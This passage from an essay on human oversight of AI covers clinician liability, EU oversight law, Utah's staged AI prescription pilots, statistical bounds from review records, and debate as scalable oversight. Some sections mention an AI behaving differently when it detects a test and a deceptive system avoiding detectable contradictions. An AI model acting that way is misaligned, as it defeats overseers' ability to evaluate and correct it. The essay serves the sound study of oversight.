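A rule that made the oncologist pay for the errors in any plan she signed would revive the old doctrine without its best justification, because her patient can also sue the hospital and the developer, both of which probably have more money than she does. The obstetrician could also at least have told the intern to stop, which gave him more control than the oncologist has over the software.

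### Signing for payment

In American teaching hospitals, an attending physician's signature can also be a request for payment. Medicare already helps pay for residents' training, so if an attending also billed for a visit in which she took no part, Medicare would pay twice for the resident's work. The teaching physician rule therefore requires records that prove she participated. During surgery, she must be present for the critical parts and immediately available throughout. The rule makes an exception for some simpler visits at primary care clinics, where an attending can supervise up to four residents without seeing each patient herself.

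The government began to enforce these requirements aggressively in the 1990s. In 1995, the University of Pennsylvania's physicians' practice agreed to pay $30 million to settle allegations about such bills. A national audit programme, Physicians at Teaching Hospitals (PATH), followed. Medical schools protested that the auditors were judging old bills by documentation standards that had become clear only with a new rule in 1996.

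The audits gave hospitals a strong financial reason to record an attending's participation, but were less suited to determining whether it helped the patient. An attending who never came cannot bill for the visit, even if the resident treated the patient perfectly. An insurer that paid the oncologist to review AI decisions on similar terms could verify only that she had taken part.

### Two proposals for medical AI

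According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, propose something more flexible, based on how American states regulate nurse practitioners. The FDA would place each autonomous medical AI in one of three groups:

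- Independent: the AI works without a physician, within the uses and patient groups the FDA has approved.
- Collaborative: a physician writes a protocol that sets out what the AI may do and how she will monitor it.
- Supervisory: a physician reviews every diagnosis, treatment and prescription before it takes effect.

One example is an AI that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, the physician might review every tenth prescription, or all those for children. Under a supervisory protocol, she would review every prescription. She would have to work at the practice, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee the product. She could also switch off some of its functions, and a regulator could revoke the protocol if things went wrong.

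This would give the signer some power to prevent a repeat. If the ear-infection AI kept choosing the wrong antibiotic for infants, she could stop it from treating infants. Someone who could only approve or reject individual prescriptions would have to catch the mistake every time. A named physician could also report problems that patients wouldn't recognise. Morrell and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.5% of incidents with medical devices reach the FDA.

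Morrell and colleagues suggest that oversight should increase with a product's risk and decrease as the evidence for it improves, but that products for critical conditions could always require a supervisory protocol. The oncologist would then have to sign every chemotherapy plan, even if the software became much better than her. They think developers and institutions would probably be liable for independent products, while physicians might share liability for supervised ones. The oncologist could therefore be most exposed to liability in the cases where she is least able to help.

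Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that the idea that physicians bear final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medicine. Clinicians often have neither the time nor the training to catch an AI's mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment rather than signs of the disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray is unlikely to discover this, but someone comparing the algorithm's results across several hospitals could.

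In an interview with Michigan Law, Price adds that a suitable clinician is often unavailable. An AI that can detect eye disease is most valuable where there is no ophthalmologist, and it loses that value if an ophthalmologist has to confirm each result. For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited tasks, such as explaining results kindly or checking them for accuracy, and to support them in that work. In the longer term, regulators would test whether an AI is safe with little or no expert supervision, and specialists would audit random samples of its work.

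Price's proposal puts more responsibility on people who can see many cases, which makes sense for errors that can't be seen in a single case. But smaller hospitals often lack the staff and equipment to test AI systems locally, as Price acknowledges, so they may be no better than their doctors at detecting a fault. And an AI that is safe on average can still be wrong about a patient whose unusual history only her own doctor knows.

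### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties of human oversight on organisations. Neither of the two main articles on the subject imposes a duty on the individual supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The company that provides the system must design it so that supervisors can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

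- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

These duties correspond closely to the conditions of knowledge, observation, control and intervention that Passi and Singh describe. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use an AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them as needed. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

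None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EY lists medical devices among those products, so the duties would probably not apply to the oncologist's software until 2028. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures that support employees' learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that employees know enough about it.

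It is unclear how Article 26 would apply to the oncologist. If "necessary competence" means being able to recognise a wrong recommendation, nobody at her hospital has it, and the hospital arguably couldn't use the software lawfully. If it means being able to understand the system's known limits, notice obvious malfunctions and switch it off, she may well qualify. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 support the lenient reading, and the strict one would probably ban many of the most useful systems. The Omnibus calls for Commission guidelines on both articles, which may settle the question.

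Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. Training didn't protect the physicians in the Pakistan trial from faulty advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's focus on providers, because the bias also comes from the design and setting of the work. A provider can display a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long the oncologist has to review each plan.

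European data protection law already applies and addresses token involvement more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click "approve", according to guidance quoted by the Spanish data protection authority in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under that guidance, human involvement counts only if it is more than "a token gesture" and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2025, the Dutch authority published similar guidance requiring people to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's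 *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. The court therefore considered what had determined the outcome, not just the lender's formal authority to decide.

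Under these rules, a nominal signature does little to help the organisation. If the oncologist's approval is only a formality, the choice of treatment could count as fully automated. Because that choice uses health data, the hospital would then generally need the patient's explicit consent or a specific basis in law, along with safeguards for her rights. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, the organisation benefits from the signature because the person who signed takes the blame. Article 22 is harder to apply when the supervisor has some real influence. The oncologist, for example, has influence over doses and allergies but not over the choice of drugs.

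### What each party could have prevented

Htin compares the parties using the Learned Hand formula, a test from American negligence law. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Finding a pattern that humans can't see would be an effectively infinite burden for an oncologist, so her failure to find it isn't negligent.

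To apply the test to the chemotherapy case, suppose the hospital uses the software for 1,000 patients a year, the faulty reading leads to the wrong treatment for 10 of them, and each injury costs $200,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. Suppose also that fifty hospitals of the same size use the software with the same analyser.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
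| The oncologist spends 20 more minutes on each plan | $100,000 | None |
| The oncologist orders an independent analysis for every patient | $3 million | $2 million |
| The hospital tests the update on 200 past patients | $50,000 | About $1.7 million |
| The developer tests the update with every brand of analyser | $200,000 | $100 million across all 50 hospitals |

The hospital's figure accounts for a 13% chance that the fault would have affected none of the 200 past patients, in which case checking their cases would miss it. By this standard of negligence, the hospital and the developer were negligent and the oncologist was not. The developer could have prevented by far the most harm for its money. Htin cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which here is the developer.

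The hospital could be accountable if the facts were different. If its laboratory had switched to an unusual unit of measurement without telling the developer, only the hospital would have known about the danger. The same would be true if the hospital had used the software for children when the developer had tested it only on adults.

The comparison also assumes that someone eventually finds the fault. An oncologist who sees one patient do badly has little reason to suspect the software, since chemotherapy often fails. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) observes that mistakes by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting doesn't cover problems such as worse results in particular groups of patients. A lawsuit or a correction is unlikely unless the hospital or the developer compares outcomes across many patients.

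Even when the patient suspects the software, she may not be able to prove what went wrong inside it. Htin proposes that after an unexplained injury, courts presume the developer was negligent unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, similarly lets a court presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under the directive she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, so she can receive compensation even if nobody is to blame.

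Htin prefers negligence to this kind of strict liability, partly because developers who must pay for every unforeseeable failure may release fewer useful products. But a developer that could escape liability by following a standard would have less reason to look for dangers the standard omits.

Even if the hospital and the developer paid for the errors that the oncologist couldn't detect, she would still answer for the ones she could. Her licensing board may also penalize her, and an insurer can't take on those penalties. A lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) thinks there is still too little case law to predict how courts will divide liability for AI agents, but notes that physicians remain accountable to their licensing boards.

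Suppose the patient had phoned after the first dose to report numb fingers, and the oncologist had continued the treatment because the software still recommended it. Numb fingers are a familiar warning sign with some chemotherapy drugs, and the oncologist would have had this information when the software did not. A court could fairly hold the oncologist liable for the harm from the later doses, and the developer for the harm from the first.

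## Can autonomy be extended step by step when the supervisor cannot judge the work?

Someone decides how much an AI may do without a person checking first. Hospitals make that decision about every resident, usually one task at a time. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities. Each is a whole task, such as treating a patient with pneumonia or inserting a chest drain, that a supervisor can hand over once the resident is ready.

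For each activity, the resident moves up through five levels: watching, working with a supervisor in the room, working with a supervisor quickly available, working unsupervised, and supervising others. So the same resident may treat pneumonia alone but still need a supervisor in the room when inserting a chest drain.

Supervisors who entrust a resident with more independence are predicting how the resident will treat future patients, so they look for more than skill. They want to know whether a resident who reports a normal abdomen really examined it, and whether the resident will phone when they don't know what to do. Suppose one resident gets 10 cases in 100 wrong but phones the attending about eight of them, and the attending corrects those. Another gets five wrong and never phones. The first resident's patients are safer, with two wrong treatments instead of five.

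Supervisors don't judge these qualities very consistently. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, note that attendings vary considerably in how much autonomy they grant. Pooling ratings makes them more consistent. If two attendings' ratings of the same residents correlate at only 0.3, the average of ten such ratings would correlate at about 0.8 with the average of ten others. But pooling can't remove a mistake that attendings share, such as taking confidence for competence. Supervisors also have little evidence about some residents. Emergency departments define entrustable activities by illness or complaint, and a doctor there for one month may see a particular complaint only once.

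### How long residents worked alone in Taiwan

Chen and colleagues also tested how much independence is safe. They analysed 258,738 visits to three urban emergency departments in Taiwan between 2015 and 2019, nearly all at one academic hospital. For each patient, they measured the time from the resident's first order to the attending's first recorded change or note. The main outcome was whether patients who had gone home came back within 72 hours.

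| Time before the attending's first entry | Patients sent home | Came back | Adjusted odds of coming back (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 84,709 | 3.2% | 1 (reference) |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 83,861 | 3.2% | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09) |
| 120 to 210 minutes | 21,483 | 3.7% | 1.11 (1.03 to 1.21) |
| Over 210 minutes | 5,322 | 4.3% | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.45) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that 30 to 120 minutes of independent practice may be beneficial and longer periods require caution. The odds of dying within seven days were about a third lower for patients in the 30-to-120-minute group than for those whose attending stepped in sooner.

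Attendings probably went first to the patients who worried them, which is a more believable explanation than later visits preventing a third of the deaths. They stepped in sooner for patients with fast heartbeats, low blood pressure, cancer or heart failure. The analysis adjusted for these factors, but it couldn't adjust for how ill a patient looked.

The longer times have a similar problem. Only patients who stayed in the department for more than three and a half hours could be in the last group, and people with complicated illnesses tend to stay longer. Patients in that group may have come back because their cases were difficult, regardless of who treated them.

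In another 8,489 cases, the attending made no recorded entry before the patient left, and only 2.7% of these patients came back. This doesn't show that having no supervisor is best, because these patients were younger and healthier. All but three of the visits also fell between August and January, which suggests a gap in the record-keeping.

The study is therefore compatible with it being safe to let residents treat stable patients independently for an hour or two (it excluded patients in the critical care area). An attending was on duty throughout and could judge the resident's plan whenever she looked at it. Attendings also seem to have adjusted to the residents' experience. The odds that they stepped in within 30 minutes were 1.5 times as high in August, when the training year begins, as in January.

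Giving trainees too little autonomy may harm their future patients, which a study of current patients can't detect. In *Graded autonomy in medical education*, Halpern and Detsky (2014) describe how American rules on working hours and supervision have gradually eroded the practice of giving residents more independence in steps. They see little evidence that the change helped. In one study, intensive care patients did no better with an attending physician in the unit overnight than with residents who could phone one. They want regulators to compare models of supervision and to follow the future patients of doctors trained under each.

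A resident who never decides anything alone may be a worse doctor in ten years. That concern gives little reason to grant an AI autonomy, because developers can improve an AI while people still approve all of its work. The main reasons to grant it autonomy are to save doctors' time and to reach patients who would otherwise go without care.

### Proposals to entrust AI

Gin and colleagues (2025) propose treating AI tools as trustees within ten Cate's framework. McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-PACE* that this means assessing a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence, much as supervisors assess a trainee's. They add that teachers must assess whether a trainee using the tool has enough clinical judgment to evaluate it.

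Ability is the most familiar of the three. Integrity could mean that the AI's account of what it did is true, which a supervisor can test by comparing a few accounts with the logs. Benevolence could mean that it serves the patient's interests rather than, say, those of a drug company that pays the developer. Both are hard to judge from conversation, because developers can train a system to sound candid and caring whether or not it is reliable.

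Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, cite research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-written answers. They propose three levels of authority for clinical AI:

- Monitoring: the AI flags discrepancies and suspicious cases but takes no action.
- Recommendation: the AI proposes and prioritises, and a person can review everything it produces.
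- Limited participation: the AI acts within clearly defined uses, under continued supervision.

An AI is given more autonomy only after it has accumulated evidence of safe and stable behaviour, including the results of human review. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a system with acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall in high-risk cases. They would also send doubtful cases to a stronger model before a person sees them, so that false alarms don't overwhelm the reviewers.

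Both proposals depend on someone recognising failures when they happen. If reviewers approve faulty work, it still counts as evidence for giving the AI more autonomy.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has put staged autonomy into practice. The state can suspend some of its rules for companies testing AI products, and in January 2026 it let one of them, Doctronic, begin using AI to renew prescriptions. The AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

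The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Two later pilots have a similar structure. Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

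| Pilot | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily | Sample each week |

Under its agreement, Doctronic will measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no pass mark. For Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement in the first stage and more than 99% in the second.

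In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to stop immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill decision and the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care". This argument holds only if the physicians catch the AI's mistakes. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

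Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewal recommendations.

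The second look covered only the recommendations that the first physician had questioned, so it could only raise the figure. The first physician would have accepted about 655 of the 720 recommendations. If a second physician had reviewed those too and questioned 9% of them, there would have been about 59 more disputed renewals.

The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 69% of its clinical referrals and called the rest overly cautious. If all of the referrals were clinical, then out of 1,000 requests the AI rightly referred about 193 and recommended about 22 renewals that neither physician would approve. By the reviewers' standard, it referred about 90% of the cases that needed a physician, or 75% if the first physician's doubts were always justified. This share matters more than the overall rate of agreement for an AI that will work alone.

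The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss whatever it hadn't asked about. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, for example, a physician reading its summary may find nothing wrong with renewing a blood thinner. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better access to records and outside validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot.

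About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the possible harm in its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot was still in its first stage when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, so these results come from a period when a physician had to approve every renewal.

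In the later stages, a prescription renewal can still carry a doctor's name. The agreement protects the doctor from certain state discipline if she is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient, though an injured patient can still sue Doctronic. Utah has in effect acknowledged that the doctor's signature is nominal, which is fairer to her than pretending she checked the renewal.

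### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI fails with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others, and that a reviewer recognises every failure. The chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

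After 250 clean cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. An AI that fails 1.2% of the time would still make 1,200 bad decisions in 100,000 renewals. Rare disasters are even harder to exclude. If the AI makes a fatal mistake once in 5,000 cases, there is a 95% chance that none will occur in the first 250.

Reviewers also miss failures. If a reviewer detects only a share *d* of them, she sees a failure with probability *dp*, and the bound becomes 3/(*dn*):

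| Clean cases | Reviewer detects every failure | Detects half | Detects a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

A thousand clean cases from a reviewer who detects a tenth of failures are no stronger evidence than 100 from a reviewer who detects them all. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages missed two thirds of the faulty ones. At a detection rate of one third, 250 clean cases would leave an upper bound of 3.6% on the failure rate. If the payroll manager approves 250 changes to code she can't read, she detects none of the skipped shift records, so her clean record puts no limit on how often the agent skips them.

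Planting errors gives the company only an estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 5 of 10 planted errors, the low end of that estimate is about 20%. At that detection rate, 250 cases in which the reviewer found no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 6%.

Legion's first pass mark, more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, permits up to four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. The second, more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000, permits up to nine, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. These limits on disagreement are also limits on failure only if the reviewers are nearly always right.

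Such a pass mark is misleading when the reviewer is less competent than the agent. If their errors were independent, the payroll manager who is right on 80% of shifts would agree only 77% of the time with an agent that is right on 95%. The agent would fail Legion's test, mostly because it was right on shifts she got wrong. An agent that made the same mistakes as her would pass with 100%, and so would any agent whose work she approved unread. Utah's slides report that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good evidence that its recommendations resemble a typical physician's, but agreement can't show that an AI is better than the people reviewing it.

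Evidence also accumulates slowly once the AI works alone. Suppose it handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 1% of them wrong, while physicians review 5% of the renewals and detect half of the errors they see. The AI makes ten errors a month, and the physicians find about one every four months.

### Why a resident's record is easier to rely on

An attending who has watched a resident treat 20 patients with pneumonia knows more about the resident than those 20 cases show, because the resident went to medical school and passed the same kind of examinations as she did. If the resident adjusts an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys, the attending can reasonably expect the same care with a heart drug.

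Extending an AI's record in this way is riskier, because the AI may do well on difficult cases and then fail on an easy one that differs from its training data in a way nobody noticed. The pneumonia algorithm that had learned features of one hospital is an example. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one case per drug. If ten of those patients took a blood thinner and the AI handled all ten correctly, its failure rate on blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

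Counting cases separately for each kind of drug would therefore provide much stronger evidence than a single overall count, and would be closer to ten Cate's idea of entrusting one activity at a time. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall.

A developer can also change an AI's behaviour overnight, whereas a resident changes gradually and usually for the better. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications after reviewers found some of its referrals overly cautious. That may well be sensible, but it would make wrongful approvals more likely, and the first stage would have tested a more cautious system than the one that goes on to work alone. A company that makes such a change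 should repeat at least part of the first stage.

Copies of an AI also share their errors. A resident who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together endangers only their own patients, and a colleague on the next shift may notice the mistake. An AI with the same false belief endangers every patient who takes both drugs wherever it works, and a second copy will probably approve the combination too. The number of cases between failures is therefore a poor guide to how many patients one undiscovered fault could harm.

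Finally, an AI may behave differently when it can detect a test. Residents do this too, and may wash their hands more carefully when the attending is watching, but software can do it much more consistently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. Engineers designed that deliberately, but an AI could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

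In Utah's staged scheme, the AI could behave differently when unsupervised if anything in its input revealed whether a physician would review the case before the renewal was issued. The developer can remove such clues, and the state can compare the AI's behaviour before and after each promotion. If the AI recommends renewal for 72% of requests in the first stage and 85% in the second, although the patients are similar and the AI has not been updated, the state or the developer should find out why.

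### Testing an AI more thoroughly than a resident

In other ways, evidence about an AI is easier to gather. No resident can treat 60,000 patients before starting work, but a hospital could run an AI on 60,000 old cases in a few days. If the AI made no errors and the hospital knew the right answer to every case, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.005%. The hospital could include hundreds of patients on each blood thinner instead of waiting for them to turn up. It could also rerun the same cases after every update.

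Testing on old cases requires knowing the right answers, which is difficult. If the cases record only what physicians decided, the test measures agreement with those physicians, including their mistakes. Cases that also record what happened to the patient, such as a dangerous bleed, are better evidence, though a patient can bleed even after a sensible prescription or escape harm after a reckless one. Old cases may also differ from new ones, and then even 60,000 of them don't give a reliable bound.

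A hospital can also give an AI the same case many times, which wouldn't work with a resident who remembers it. The tester might change only the patient's kidney function and see whether the recommendation changes when it should, or repeat the case unchanged. If the AI approves the same renewal 60 times in 100 and refuses it 40 times, and only one answer can be right, at least 40 of its answers are wrong. Even a supervisor who knows nothing about the drug can discover this. But if the AI gives the same wrong answer all 100 times, repetition won't reveal the mistake.

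## Can a less competent supervisor check the work by other means?

Some checks take less skill than judging an AI's answer, such as repeating a case to see whether the AI contradicts itself. A hard sudoku can take an hour to fill in, but checking the finished grid takes a couple of minutes. The checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. She doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer, and a dishonest solver can't fool her, because any wrong grid breaks at least one of these rules.

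Checking a medical diagnosis takes most of the work of making one. Suppose an AI attributes a woman's tiredness, weight gain and low mood to an underactive thyroid. Depression or a side effect of a drug would also explain all three symptoms. To judge whether the diagnosis fits this patient, the supervisor has to think of the alternatives, know which tests would separate them, and notice what nobody has asked about. In Google's experiment, supervising physicians reliably removed details that the interview didn't support, but they made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better.

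Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, finds the same contrast in university mathematics, where some checking takes little effort and some takes nearly as much competence as doing the work. He proposes that students delegate to AI only as much as they can verify independently. Under that rule, the payroll manager couldn't use an agent to write code unless she found a way to check the code without reading it.

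Checking work can even be harder than doing it. *Confirmation bias* cites a study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly incorrect program was wrong, though they could write a correct one for the same problem.

### Checking without reading the work

The payroll manager can't read the code, but she can compare the number of records before and after the calculation. If 4,000 shift records go in and only 3,940 appear in the results, she knows that 60 are missing, which she wouldn't have learned from the code or the agent's summary. The difficulty is knowing what to check, since the record counts would match if the code kept every record but applied the wrong Sunday rate.

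*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks justifies accepting an AI's claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Asking the AI whether it is sure doesn't qualify, because it can answer fluently whether or not the claim is true. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence either, but they can help the supervisor decide what to check next.

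One of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's schedule has any conflicts. She can pick one requirement at random, such as a speaker's free afternoon, and compare it with the records. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, a single random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. To have a 95% chance, she would have to check 190 requirements, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

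Freivalds' test is far more efficient. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 100 rows and 100 columns, and reports the answer *C*. The usual method takes about a million multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list *r* of 100 zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 30,000 multiplications. If any number in *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half of the time. After ten rounds, a wrong answer has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing, and the checker has done less than a third of the multiplications the usual method needs.

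The organiser's check can only find a fault where she looks. Each round of Freivalds' test combines numbers from the whole table, so it has an even chance of revealing a single wrong number, wherever that number is. Few kinds of work have a test like this, and someone with the relevant expertise has to invent it.

People also make mistakes while checking. Suppose the organiser misreads one requirement in 50 and rejects the schedule as soon as a check seems to fail. A perfect schedule would then pass all 35 checks only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for reviews long enough to expose false claims but short enough that true ones usually pass.

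Splitting an argument into small steps doesn't always make it easier to judge. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each participant saw only one step of an argument. The participants flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step can look sound by itself and still be wrong because a word had a different meaning in an earlier step.

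### Letting two AI systems argue

If the supervisor doesn't know where to look, another AI might be able to show her. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight (methods meant to let a less capable judge evaluate a more capable AI system). Two equally capable systems take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question. Each can attack the other's arguments, and the judge then picks a winner.

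Suppose the two systems are debating whether the new payroll code pays everyone correctly. The first argues that it does. The second replies that the code skips any shift with an empty field, and points to a warehouse worker's shift on 3 March. The manager can't follow a dispute about thousands of lines of code, but she can look up that one shift and see that the worker wasn't paid for it. If the second system had invented the problem, the first could have pointed to the payment.

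The proposal works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute. This is plausible when the argument ends in something the judge can look up, but less so when she has to choose between two confident accounts of how a database handles empty fields.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the rest. The researchers also tried both arrangements with weaker AI models as judges. The table shows how often the judges were right.

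| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved significantly after a debate and didn't improve with a single adviser. But the debate group started unusually low. If its members had tossed a coin for their second answer, they would have risen from 41.3% to 50% on average. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the adviser group about 80, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. The experiment is encouraging for debate, but the true effect may well be smaller than the 16-point improvement.

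Debate did not reliably make the AI judges more accurate. It significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly hurt Gemma-3-4B, a small model, while the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of these models already knew the facts, so debate could add little. A judge who is already right can also switch to the wrong answer after hearing a good argument for it.

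People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so a company that relied on them would have to send the other 72% to someone else. When the researchers combined several people's judgments and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy.

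### Better than taking the AI's word for it?

A supervisor in that experiment who skipped the debate and accepted Claude Sonnet 4's own answer would have beaten the debate group by more than 25 percentage points, because the model was right about 85% of the time before it read anything. The single adviser did badly because the researchers made it argue for the false statement half of the time instead of letting it give its own best answer.

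*Confirmation bias* therefore proposes a stricter test. A method of oversight should give better results than simply deferring to the AI, which is often reasonable for someone who knows less than the AI does. The paper reports two studies in which people knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was an older OpenAI model. When the researchers asked it the questions directly beforehand, it got exactly three of each person's four right. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the AI for several minutes. If they had accepted its original answers, they would have scored 75%.

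People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI simply gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, put together useful information from several questions, or both. By a rough calculation, people also ended up with the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions where the AI's original answer was right. There were three times as many of those questions, so people got fewer right answers overall than the AI had originally given.

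Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The difference wasn't significant overall, but they did significantly better when the AI was wrong. That improvement matters if the AI's rare errors are very harmful, or if a supervisor can send doubtful cases to an expert. But contradictions may become harder to find as AI systems get more consistent, and a system that set out to deceive would presumably avoid them.

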